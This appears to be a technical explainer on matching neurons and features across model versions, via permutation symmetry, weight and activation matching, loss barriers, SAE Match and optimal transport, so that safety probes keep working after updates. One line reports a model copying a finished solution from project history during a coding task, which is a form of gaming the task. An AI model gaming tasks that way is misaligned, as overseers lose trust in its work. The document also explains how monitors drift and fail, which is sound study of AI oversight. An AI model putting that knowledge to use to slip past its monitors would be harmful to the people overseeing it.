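# Permutation symmetry and optimal transport for comparing internal representations in safety audits

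## What a monitored feature is, and why its label can move

Comparing the internal representations of two neural networks means working out which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other. Researchers do this to merge models, to study what training changes, and to keep safety monitors working. Such a monitor measures one internal quantity that someone has given a label, such as "request for help with a cyberattack". If the developer trains the model further or replaces it, that quantity may track something else, or the thing it tracked may appear elsewhere in the network. An auditor then has to check whether the label still fits.

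### Activations, units and features

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result and usually passes each result through a simple fixed function. ReLU, a common choice, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The resulting list is the layer's activation vector, and each entry is a unit, or "neuron" in older usage. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, and fine-tuning is extra training that starts from a finished model's weights.

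Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or a piece of one), and each layer reads from this vector and adds its own contribution to it. The entries of the residual stream also count as units.

A single unit often has no clear interpretation, so researchers talk about features, which are patterns that the model represents in one unit or across many. They describe a feature that extends over many units as a direction, which is a list of coefficients, one per unit. The feature's strength on an input is the sum of the units' activations, each multiplied by its coefficient.

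A linear probe is a direction fitted to labelled examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a typical method in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They run labelled prompts through the model, record the activations at one layer near the middle, fit a small classifier to the labels, and act whenever a new prompt's score passes a threshold. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns many directions without labels and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Each learned direction is called a latent, or SAE feature. A person or another model names it afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest.

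### Monitors on models that keep changing

Probes appeal to developers mainly because they add little computation. The model already computes its activations, so only the probe itself is extra. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends them as an initial filter that passes suspicious conversations to checks requiring more computation. Work by Kramár and colleagues informed misuse probes that Google DeepMind runs on user-facing versions of its Gemini models.

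Claude Fable 5, a language model that Anthropic released in June 2026, relies heavily on a probe to detect harmful cyber use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the probe screens all traffic using the model's internal activations. Whatever it flags goes to a separately trained language model, and the two verdicts together determine whether the conversation is blocked. If it is, an older and weaker model takes over on most interfaces. When Anthropic ran a software exploitation benchmark with these safeguards on, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes.

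The company also ran probes on every transcript for most of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It fitted them to detect dishonesty, reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task), emotions and awareness of being under evaluation. Because the weights change during post-training, a probe fitted at the start and never refitted is being applied to a somewhat different network by the end.

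A probe's label summarizes the examples used to fit it, so it can be imprecise even when nothing has changed. One of these probes, labeled "feeling bored", unexpectedly flagged a coding session in which the model had found the finished solution in the project's history and copied from it. The flag was useful, but not as a sign of boredom. An auditor checking whether a feature has "kept its meaning" therefore starts with only an approximate idea of what it meant.

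Anthropic also updated Fable 5 after its release. Fable 5.1 followed in September, with safeguards designed to block the same risky exchanges as before, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next upgrade on 9 November. Fable therefore had three versions in five months, while what monitors had to detect stayed much the same.

Reusing an old probe unchanged after a model update is risky. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found one update that raised a frozen probe's false alarms from 1.01% to 15.12% of benign prompts, though the probe still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones about as well as before. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that the signal usually survives fine-tuning and attributes much of the damage to drift, which leaves the frozen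 direction misaligned with the signal.

### Two units change places

Drift is gradual, but a label can also stop matching its feature suddenly, without any change in the model's behaviour. A very small network is enough to show how.

Suppose the input is a pair of numbers: x₁ counts the hacking terms in a prompt and x₂ counts the cookery terms. There are two hidden units (hidden meaning between input and output) and one output:

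- unit 1 = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- unit 2 = ReLU(2x₂)
- output = 3 × unit 1 + 5 × unit 2

Unit 1 is active when hacking terms outnumber cookery terms, so an analyst labels it "hacking" and sets an alarm for values above 2.5. If we swap the two units along with their weights, unit 1 becomes ReLU(2x₂), with outgoing weight 5, and unit 2 becomes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with outgoing weight 3.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Unit 1 before | Unit 2 before | Output before | Unit 1 after | Unit 2 after | Output after |
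|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1), mostly hacking | 3 | 2 | 19 | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| (0, 3), only cookery | 0 | 6 | 30 | 6 | 0 | 30 |

The swap only changes the order in which the network adds two terms, so the output is the same for every input. But the alarm on unit 1 now misses the hacking prompt and goes off for the recipe. Testing the network only by its outputs could not reveal the swap.

A probe that reads both units has the same problem. With coefficients (1, −1), its score on the first input is 3 − 2 = 1 before the swap and 2 − 3 = −1 after it. To restore the old score, somebody has to reorder the coefficients to (−1, 1), which requires knowing that the units were swapped. The directions in a sparse autoencoder need the same correction.

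### The general rule, and how many relabellings there are

For a network with one hidden layer, write the output as W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Here W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights into and out of the hidden layer, b₁ and b₂ are the biases, and σ is the fixed function that acts on each unit separately. A reordering of the hidden units is a permutation matrix P, a table of zeros with a single 1 in each row and column. The relabelled network has

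- P W₁ in place of W₁,
- P b₁ in place of b₁,
- W₂ Pᵀ in place of W₂, where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns exchanged.

The hidden activations become σ(P W₁x + P b₁). Because σ applies the same function to each unit, reordering the units before or after applying it gives the same result, so this equals P σ(W₁x + b₁). The outgoing weights then contribute Pᵀ, which undoes P, so the output is unchanged. In a deeper network, each layer's weights are reordered on one side to match that layer's units and on the other to match the previous layer's. *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) gives the full formula.

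A layer with n units has n! possible orderings (n factorial, the product of all whole numbers up to n). Ten units have 3,628,800 orderings. For 4,096 units, an ordinary width in a language model, the number of orderings has about 13,000 digits. In a plain layered network, each hidden layer can be reordered independently, so the total is the product of the counts for each layer. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) credits the observation to Hecht-Nielsen (1990).

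Some networks allow sign flips as well. Tanh, an S-shaped function that many older networks used, is odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Reversing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights and bias therefore reverses the sign of its activation, and reversing its outgoing weights too leaves the network's output unchanged, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out. A monitor that flagged high values on that unit would then have to flag low ones. Counting both reorderings and sign flips, ten tanh units have about 3.7 billion equivalent arrangements. ReLU is not odd, so its units don't allow these sign flips.

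Sussmann showed in 1992 that if two tanh networks with a single hidden layer compute exactly the same function, and neither contains a unit that could be removed without changing the output, then they differ only in the order of their units and the reversal of some signs. An auditor comparing two such networks knows that a correct matching exists and only has to find it. But a model before and after fine-tuning does not compute exactly the same function, so for real checkpoints auditors need experiments to establish whether a good match exists.

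Transformers also have relabellings, some of which flip signs. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) gives an example in which coordinate 17 of one checkpoint is minus coordinate 203 of another, while both compute the same function. Sweeney concludes that "which neuron is this?" has no answer until one fixes a coordinate system.

The symmetry matters because ordinary training doesn't fix the order of a model's units. If two training runs start from different random weights, there is no particular reason to expect the unit in position 17 to play the same role in both.

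### What "means the same" can mean

Auditors and researchers use the phrase in at least three senses, and the toy network can separate them.

A feature may respond to the same inputs in both models. It may lie along the same direction, so that each model adds the same vector, in the same coordinates, to its activations when the feature is active. Or it may have the same effect on the output, so that strengthening or removing it changes both models' behaviour in the same way.

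Swapping the two units changes the hacking feature's direction from (1, 0) to (0, 1) but leaves its inputs and effect the same. An auditor therefore learns little from comparing directions between two models until someone has aligned their coordinates. If the units instead keep their order and only the input to unit 1 changes, from x₁ − x₂ to x₂ − x₁, the direction and effect stay the same, but the unit now responds to cookery instead of hacking.

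The troublesome case for safety is a feature that still responds to the same inputs but loses its effect. If unit 1's outgoing weight were 0 instead of 3, the unit would respond to hacking prompts exactly as before, and any monitor on it would give the same readings, but the unit would no longer influence the output. Something similar can happen in practice. A language model may represent a request as harmful and refuse because of that, while a later version may represent the harm just as clearly and still comply. Shire and Kim cite a study of compressed models which found that an intact ranking of inputs by a harm probe does not guarantee that the compressed model still refuses.

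How much this matters depends on the monitor's job. A filter that screens incoming requests, like the one on Fable 5, needs a feature that responds to the right inputs and a probe that reads along the right direction. It doesn't need the third sense, because the filter does the blocking itself. A monitor meant to warn of what the model is about to do needs the third sense too. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for another of its tools, which translates activations into short English descriptions. According to Anthropic, a description indicates that the model associates its situation with a concept, but doesn't establish that the model is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

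### What the auditor has to compare

The easiest comparison is between same-base fine-tunes, where one model was trained from the other or both were trained from the same starting weights. Unit 17 of the new model started out as unit 17 of the old one, so a sensible first guess is that the two still do the same job. Sweeney's examples include Qwen2.5, a family of models with published weights, and its versions for mathematics and for following instructions.

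Comparing models from separate training runs is harder. Even if their architectures are identical, their weights started from different values, so a unit's number in one model is no help in finding its counterpart in the other. Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 come from separate runs, although their names suggest a minor update. An auditor who knows only the version number therefore has to ask the developer whether the new model was trained from scratch.

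With a new architecture, even the shapes of the representations differ. A probe with 4,096 coefficients cannot score a vector of 5,120 numbers, a one-to-one pairing must leave some units unmatched, and it may be unclear which layers to compare. The distinction between a new architecture and an ordinary update is not always clear. One of the public releases that Shire and Kim examined enlarged the vocabulary, and several changed settings for handling long texts, but the width and number of layers stayed the same, so the old probe could still run.

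Researchers have taken four approaches to the matching problem, which differ mostly over what should be matched. Advocates of one-to-one matching hold that much of the apparent difference between two networks comes from the order of their units, so they use weights or activations to find the best pairing of units and carry each label to the paired unit. Optimal transport lets one unit match several others, each with a share of the match, because several units in the second model may together do what one unit does in the first. Other researchers match whole activation spaces instead of units, by fitting a rotation or a more general linear map from one model's space to the other's and applying it to the monitored direction. A fourth group considers any kind of resemblance weak evidence, and judges a match by strengthening or removing the feature in both models and checking whether their outputs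 change in the same way.

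## The case for matching units one to one

Two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same task from different random starting weights, usually end up about equally accurate. Advocates of one-to-one matching suspect that both have learned largely the same units in a different order.

### Pairing units by how they respond

Activation matching pairs units that respond alike. Li, Yosinski and colleagues introduced an early form of it in *Convergent Learning* (2015). It has four steps:

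1. Run the same inputs through both models and record the activations at one layer. Each unit now has a list of numbers, one per input.
2. Compute the correlation between every unit in model A and every unit in model B. For activations a and b with means μₐ and μ_b and standard deviations σₐ and σ_b, the correlation is the average of (a − μₐ)(b − μ_b) over all inputs, divided by σₐσ_b. It is 1 if the two units rise and fall exactly together and near 0 if they have no linear relationship. The scale of the activations makes no difference.
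3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Mathematicians call this the assignment problem.
4. Move each label from its unit in A to that unit's partner in B.

Suppose a layer has three units, and step 2 gives these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Greedy matching, which goes down the rows and gives each unit the best partner still free, can miss the best overall pairing. Here it matches A1 with B1 (0.9), A2 with B2 (0.2), and A3 with B3 (0.7), for a total of 1.8. Matching A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 instead raises the total to 0.8 + 0.85 + 0.7 = 2.35. None of the other four pairings exceeds 1.3. The greedy pairing would have moved a label on A2 to B2, which barely resembles A2.

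Nobody can check every pairing in a layer of thousands of units. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without doing so. Every complete pairing uses exactly one entry from each row and one from each column, so subtracting a constant from a whole row or column changes all the totals equally and leaves their ranking alone. The algorithm first turns similarities into costs, here by subtracting each from 0.9, the largest. It then subtracts the smallest cost in each row from that row, and does the same for the columns:

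| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| A3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

No entry is negative, so no pairing can have a lower total than one that uses only zeros. A2's only zero is at B1, which leaves B2 for A1 and B3 for A3. In larger tables, the first round of subtractions often leaves too few usable zeros to pair every unit, so the algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns until there are enough. The running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of units, which is manageable for a layer of several thousand.

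The matching with the highest total similarity may not give a monitored unit its best partner. A1 resembles B1 more than B2, and is matched to B2 only because A2 has no good partner other than B1. An auditor who cares only about a monitor on A1 might reasonably choose B1. Li and colleagues also tried matching each unit to the one it most resembles, which lets several units share a partner.

Matching by correlation has two other limits. First, it treats a correlation of −0.95 as a very poor match, although the two units may carry the same information with the sign reversed. Signed matching allows for this. Second, correlations describe only the inputs used to compute them. If those inputs include no requests for help with a cyberattack, two units can correlate almost perfectly and still respond differently to such requests, which the monitor is meant to catch.

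### How many units have a partner

Li and colleagues used the ImageNet collection of photographs to train four image classifiers modelled on AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. The only intended difference between the four was their random starting weights, and their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. A unit in these networks is a channel, a pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image.

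Some units had almost perfect counterparts. In the first layer, 83% of one network's units had a partner in another network with a correlation above 0.5. The share fell to 63% in the second layer, 37% in the third and 8% in the fourth, then recovered to 25% in the fifth. Mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, gave similar results, so the low shares probably weren't caused by using correlation. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core of features, while each also learns some that the other lacks.

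The networks may also divide the same work differently. Li and colleagues imagine one network using six units to represent human faces and another using five. One-to-one matching then leaves the sixth unit with an almost unrelated partner. To look for such cases, they predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. On average, 4.7 units were enough to predict a first-layer unit reasonably well, and 2.5 were enough for a second-layer unit. In the deeper layers the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not fully explain why.

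Pairing worked worst in the middle layers, which is a problem for monitoring because probes usually read a layer near the middle of a model. The networks tested were small image classifiers from a decade ago, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. But the method gives the auditor a separate correlation for each unit. If a monitored unit's best match has a correlation of 0.3, the other model has no good unit to transfer its label to, even if the layer's total is high.

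### Pairing units by their weights

Activation matching needs suitable inputs. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) proposed weight matching, an alternative that needs no inputs. Two units with the same incoming weights and bias compute the same thing, so similar weights suggest a similar role.

The two-unit network from the previous section is small enough to do by hand. Its "hacking" unit has incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weight 3, and its cookery unit has (0, 2) and 5. The relabelled copy lists them in the opposite order. The score for a pair is the sum of the products of corresponding weights:

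- original unit 1 with the copy's unit 1: (1 × 0) + (−1 × 2) + (3 × 5) = 13
- original unit 1 with the copy's unit 2: (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) + (3 × 3) = 11
- original unit 2 with the copy's unit 1: (0 × 0) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 5) = 29
- original unit 2 with the copy's unit 2: (0 × 1) + (2 × −1) + (5 × 3) = 13

Keeping the units in order gives a total score of 26 and swapping them gives 40, so the best assignment recovers the swap. Finding it requires comparing total scores across all units, because unit 1 alone scores higher with the wrong partner, where large weights inflate the product.

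Deeper networks are harder. With two hidden layers there are three tables of weights, W₁, W₂ and W₃, and two permutations to find, P₁ and P₂. Weight matching looks for the permutations that maximise

⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + ⟨W₃ᴬ, W₃ᴮP₂ᵀ⟩,

where ⟨X, Y⟩ means multiplying the entries of X and Y that share a position and adding the results. This is the same as minimising the squared distance between the two sets of weights, because reordering does not change their sizes.

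The middle term contains both permutations because W₂ connects the two hidden layers. The best order for one layer therefore depends on the order of the other. Activation matching avoids this dependence because it can match each layer separately. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that choosing the permutations jointly is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, so no known method solves every large case in practical time.

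They therefore settle for an approximation, and improve one layer at a time:

1. Start by leaving every unit in its place.
2. Pick a hidden layer and hold the order of all the others fixed. What remains is an ordinary assignment problem. For the first hidden layer, the table of similarities is W₁ᴬ(W₁ᴮ)ᵀ + (W₂ᴬ)ᵀP₂W₂ᴮ, in which the first term compares incoming weights and the second outgoing ones.
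3. Solve it, update that layer's order and move to another layer, visiting them in random order.
4. Stop when a full pass changes nothing.

The procedure usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. No step can lower the total, so it always ends, though possibly at a pairing that is not the best overall. Starting from the original order suits models fine-tuned from the same base.

### Loss barriers and the single-basin conjecture

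Nobody knows the true pairing between two independently trained networks, so researchers have mostly judged pairings indirectly, by averaging the two networks' weights and checking whether the result still works. The usual measure is the loss barrier:

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over λ from 0 to 1 of { L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − [λL(θ_A) + (1 − λ)L(θ_B)] }

Here θ_A and θ_B are the full sets of weights, L is the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce), and λ sets the proportions of the mixture. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are called "linearly mode connected".

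The order of the units alone can create a barrier. For the cookery prompt (0, 3), the toy network and its relabelled copy both output 30. Averaging their weights without matching the units gives two identical units, each ReLU(0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂) with outgoing weight 4, and an output of 12. If we undo the swap first, the average is the original network, which outputs 30.

In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that the order of units accounts for nearly all of the barrier between sufficiently wide networks. They proposed that most solutions reached by stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the standard training method) belong to a set of networks whose units can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them. After this reordering, the solutions would all lie in one basin of the loss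 landscape.

Entezari and colleagues measured barriers without reordering any units. The barrier was 0.017 for networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it was 0.49 for the same architecture and about 0.90 for two deeper ones, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They could not search all the permutations, so they trained more than 3,000 networks and found that the barriers between independent solutions looked similar to those between random reorderings of a single solution. They also proved a version of the conjecture for wide networks with one hidden layer, but only for networks that have not been trained.

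*Git Re-Basin* reported the first striking successes. Matching reduced the barrier to zero between simple layered networks on MNIST, and between ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 that were up to 32 times wider than usual. A barrier remained between ResNet-20 networks of ordinary width. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, matching cut the barrier by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no permutation can connect, though SGD would not find them. They noted that the conjecture is practically impossible to refute for wide networks, because the search may have missed a good permutation.

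### When the weights are enough

Weight matching performs about as well as activation matching on wide, fully trained networks, but Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) found in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that it does worse elsewhere. In their main experiments, with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, it failed on checkpoints from before about the 80th pass through the training data and on pruned networks, from which most of the weights had been deleted. Good pairings existed in both cases, because pairings computed from the finished, unpruned networks worked. The method depends on large weights, which appear late in training. Deleting the smallest weights did not harm it, but deleting weights at random did.

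A pairing of units computed at the end of two training runs also fitted the two networks at every earlier stage, with an error barrier of 3–8%. Without matching, the barrier between the finished networks was around 70%. An auditor with a series of checkpoints can therefore reasonably match the final ones and reuse that pairing for the earlier ones.

Matching units through a chain of models is less reliable than matching two models directly. Sharma and colleagues distinguish weak connectivity, where each pair of networks may need a different permutation, from strong connectivity, where one permutation of each network works for all pairs at once. Nearly all the evidence concerns weak connectivity. When they matched networks A and B separately to a third network, C, the barrier between A and B stayed much higher than after direct matching, although it shrank as the networks got wider. A label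 transferred from A to B through C may therefore end up on a different unit than one transferred directly.

### Why a low barrier is weak evidence about one unit

A low barrier does not prove that the units correspond. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, measured how much matching reduces the distance between two networks' weights. If the networks were the same except for the order of their units, the distance would drop to nearly zero. It dropped by about 7% for VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and by 18–20% for simpler networks, even though the barriers were small.

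Their explanation uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a table of weights as a sum of simple parts. Each part responds to one direction in the layer's input and produces one direction in its output, with a certain strength. Weight matching mostly aligns the strongest parts, which contribute most to the layer's output on real inputs, and leaves the rest poorly aligned. Even among the strong parts, Ito and colleagues measured an alignment of only about 0.2 for VGG-11 and ResNet-20, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Activation matching gave similar results.

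They also tried searching directly for the permutation with the lowest loss after averaging. This method reached barriers of 0.06 and 0.12 on the same two architectures with almost no alignment (0.04 and 0.01). Very different pairings can therefore pass the same test, and if they assign a label to different units, the barrier does not show which pairing is right.

More damaging still, a low barrier may not require matching in the first place. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged very wide networks with and without weight matching and recorded how much accuracy the average lost:

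| Network | Width | Dataset | Points lost without matching | Points lost with matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple layered network | 16× | MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Simple layered network | 16× | Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11 | 16× | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20 | 32× | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The results varied a good deal between repeats, so they don't establish that matching does harm. But accuracy stayed high even after random reordering, when nearly every unit had an arbitrary partner. (The loss barrier also came close to zero, once they had rescaled the outputs to correct the averaged network's confidence.)

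This seems to happen because, in a very wide layer, one network's weights have almost no effect on the other network's activations. The averaged network then carries out both computations in parallel at reduced strength and adds their outputs. This does not require unit 17 of one network to resemble unit 17 of the other.

A high barrier can also mislead, because it can occur even when every unit has its best available match. Averaging two networks' weights roughly averages the activations of paired units, and if two units have equal variance and a correlation of 0.4, their average has only 70% of that variance. The signal therefore shrinks from layer to layer. *REPAIR* (2022) calls this variance collapse and corrects it by rescaling the merged network's activations, which lowers the barrier without changing the matching.

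Overall loss can also miss failures that matter to a safety monitor, because it is averaged over all inputs and monitored features are often rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with hacking, and the averaged network's loss on those prompts rises by 5, which would be a severe failure. The overall loss rises by only 0.0005, far too little for these experiments to detect. An auditor should therefore check how well the monitored unit agrees with its match in the other network on inputs that contain the monitored behaviour.

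### Whether a unit can have a fixed place

Matching would be unnecessary if training always put the same feature in the same unit. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) call this neuron identifiability in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* and examine what it requires. They study layers whose weights have the form F + D ⊙ W, where F and D are tables of fixed numbers that are the same in every training run, W holds the trainable weights, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If the rows of F or D differ suitably, the units are no longer interchangeable, so the exact permutation symmetry disappears.

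Even without exact permutation symmetry, two networks trained on MNIST still had a high barrier when F was zero and D only removed some connections. Activation matching lowered the barrier about as well as it does for ordinary networks. Training was still putting features in different units. Bürgin and colleagues explain that when a unit has no connection to one pixel, neighbouring pixels often provide enough information to estimate its brightness. Two units may therefore be able to replace each other on the inputs a network actually receives, even without an exact symmetry between them.

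Which unit learns a feature depends on how large the unit's trainable weights must be to compute it. Training tends to favour small weights, so if swapping two features between units would require much larger ones, the features should end up in the same units in each training run. Large fixed values in F have this effect. With them, pairing units by their original index scored almost as well as the best pairing activation matching found, and far better than random pairings.

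The effect also depends on the data. In an experiment with 64 units and artificial inputs, averaging two networks without matching their units reduced accuracy by 46.4 percentage points when the inputs varied in only two directions, but by 6.1 points when they varied in 32. The drawback of large fixed weights is that they limit what the network can learn, and Bürgin and colleagues prove that some functions become hard to approximate.

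Developers are unlikely to accept that trade-off just to make audits easier. The three-way comparison is still useful for ordinary models. After fine-tuning, an auditor can compare the total correlation under the original numbering, the best pairing and some random pairings. If the first two totals are close, most labels have probably stayed where they were, and the auditor can then check the monitored unit's own correlation.

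### Pairing SAE features across layers

The same approach works on the latents of sparse autoencoders, whose numbering is also arbitrary. Latent 50 at one layer has no particular connection to latent 50 at the next. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) introduced SAE Match, which pairs latents across layers of one model using only the autoencoders' parameters.

It can compare directions directly because all the layers share the coordinates of the residual stream. Matching autoencoders across training runs raises further problems.

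Each latent has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which writes it back into the activations. The simplest form of SAE Match finds the permutation that minimises the total squared distance between paired decoder directions. This is again an assignment problem, with about 16,000 latents per layer. The full version also compares encoder directions and biases, but using decoder directions alone worked about as well, while using encoder directions alone worked badly.

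Differences in scale between layers complicate the matching. The autoencoders output zero for a latent unless its input exceeds a learned threshold θ. Activations grow from layer to layer, and the thresholds grow with them, while the decoder directions keep similar lengths. Two latents with similar decoder directions can therefore contribute very different amounts. Balagansky and colleagues deal with this by "folding" the threshold into the weights. They divide the encoder weights and bias by θ, multiply the decoder direction by θ, and set the threshold to 1. For example, a latent with threshold 2 and input 3 contributes 3 times its decoder direction. After folding, the input is 1.5, the decoder direction is twice as long, and the contribution is the same. The lengths of the decoder directions now reflect the scale of each layer.

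They tested the method on Gemma 2, a Google language model with openly available weights and autoencoders. A second language model compared written descriptions of the paired latents and judged whether their meanings were the same, possibly the same or different. Folding improved the matches, but almost no pairs in the early layers had the same meaning, and the share began to rise only after the tenth layer. From there, similarity faded gradually but remained substantial for about five layers.

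The early failures may come partly from the autoencoders. In the first five layers, the average number of active latents ranged from 59 to 141, and choosing autoencoders with closer averages improved the results. Early latents may also mix several meanings, which would make them hard to describe. Because the descriptions are approximate, a verdict of "same" means that two descriptions agree, which is a weaker finding than two latents responding to the same inputs.

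In another test, Balagansky and colleagues skipped a layer and estimated its output by reordering the latents from before it and applying the next layer's decoder. Beyond the tenth layer, this reduced the model's performance only slightly. Like a loss barrier, though, this test evaluates thousands of pairs together. The distance within each pair is more useful to an auditor, because pairs with a small distance tended to have similar descriptions, while a large distance suggested that a latent had no counterpart.

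SAE Match must still pair every latent with exactly one other, and Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features do not match one to one. If one latent at layer 12 covers what two latents cover at layer 13, the method can pair it with only one of them and must pair the other with a different layer 12 latent.

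## The case for optimal transport: matching one unit to several

One-to-one matching leaves some units unmatched when two layers differ in width. Even when the widths are equal, one model may have a single feature for "request for help with a cyberattack" while the other has separate features for writing malware and for breaking into networks. Advocates of optimal transport therefore match a unit to several others, giving each a share of the match.

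### Moving mass at the lowest cost

Optimal transport began as a problem about moving earth, which the mathematician Gaspard Monge posed in 1781. To apply it to two layers, researchers give every unit some "mass" and look for the cheapest way to move all the mass in model A onto the units of model B. They have to specify:

- The cost matrix C, with a row for each unit in A and a column for each unit in B. The entry Cᵢⱼ measures how different the two units are, for example as 1 minus their correlation.
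- The marginals, which are the masses aᵢ and bⱼ of the units. They add up to 1 in each model. Usually all n units in A have mass 1/n, and all m units in B have mass 1/m.

A transport plan T is a table of the same shape as C, in which Tᵢⱼ is the mass that moves from unit i to unit j. No entry can be negative, row i must add up to aᵢ, and column j must add up to bⱼ. The solution is the plan that minimises the total cost Σ CᵢⱼTᵢⱼ.

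Suppose A has two units of mass 1/2 and B has three of mass 1/3, with these costs:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| A2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

A1 matches B1 perfectly, but B1 has room for only 1/3, so 1/6 of the mass is left at A1. The same happens with A2 and B3. Both remainders go to B2:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The total cost is 0.2 × 1/6 + 0.2 × 1/6, or about 0.067. No plan can cost less, because B2 must receive 1/3 and every route to it costs 0.2 per unit of mass. Dividing A1's row by A1's mass shows that its match is two thirds B1 and one third B2. An auditor moving a monitor from A1 could read the average of B1 and B2, weighted by those shares.

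### Equal widths and the Sinkhorn algorithm

When both layers have n units of equal mass, this flexibility disappears. Multiplying the plan by n makes every row and column add up to 1. Birkhoff and von Neumann proved that the set of all such tables is a many-sided solid whose corners are the permutation matrices. The total cost is linear in the plan T, so it reaches its minimum at a corner. Unless there are ties, the best plan is therefore a one-to-one pairing, the same one the Hungarian algorithm finds. *Deep Model Merging* (2024), a survey, describes transport as a generalisation of the assignment problem.

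This weakens the argument for transport considerably. Two models of equal width can still split a feature differently, and exact transport will match a unit that holds the whole feature to only one partner. When the widths differ, units get several partners because the masses don't divide evenly, whether or not any feature has split.

To get shared matches at any width, researchers add a term that rewards spreading the mass out. They minimise

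Σ CᵢⱼTᵢⱼ + ε Σ Tᵢⱼ log Tᵢⱼ,

where ε sets the strength of the reward. This is called entropic regularisation, and the Sinkhorn algorithm solves it:

1. Replace each cost Cᵢⱼ with exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε), so that cheap routes get large numbers and expensive ones small numbers.
2. Rescale each row to add up to aᵢ.
3. Rescale each column to add up to bⱼ, which slightly upsets the rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both sets of totals are right.

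Every entry of the result is positive, so every unit in A has at least a small match with every unit in B. In the example above, B1 should receive nothing from A2. With ε = 0.1 it receives almost nothing, but about 12% of its mass comes from A2 with ε = 0.5, and about 27% with ε = 1. The models are the same in all three cases, so a share of 12% may reflect only the choice of ε rather than the features.

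Transport also compares units only in pairs. Suppose a unit in A equals the sum of two units in B that vary equally and independently. Its correlation with each is about 0.71. The cost matrix includes these two fairly good matches but not the exact match with their sum, so the best plan may assign one of the two units elsewhere. Li and colleagues test for such combinations directly by predicting a unit from a weighted sum of others.

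### Units with no counterpart

Now suppose B2 detects something that model A doesn't represent, so that both costs in its column rise from 0.2 to 1. The best plan stays the same, because B2 must still receive a third of the mass and A1 and A2 still have a sixth each left over. Only the total cost changes, from 0.067 to 0.333. An auditor who looked at the plan alone would conclude in both cases that a third of A1 matches B2.

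This kind of transport is called balanced because all the mass has to move. Partial transport lets rows and columns add up to less than their masses, with a penalty λ for each unit of mass left over in either model. Leaving a unit unmatched in both A and B adds a penalty of 2λ, so the best plan never uses a route with a cost above 2λ.

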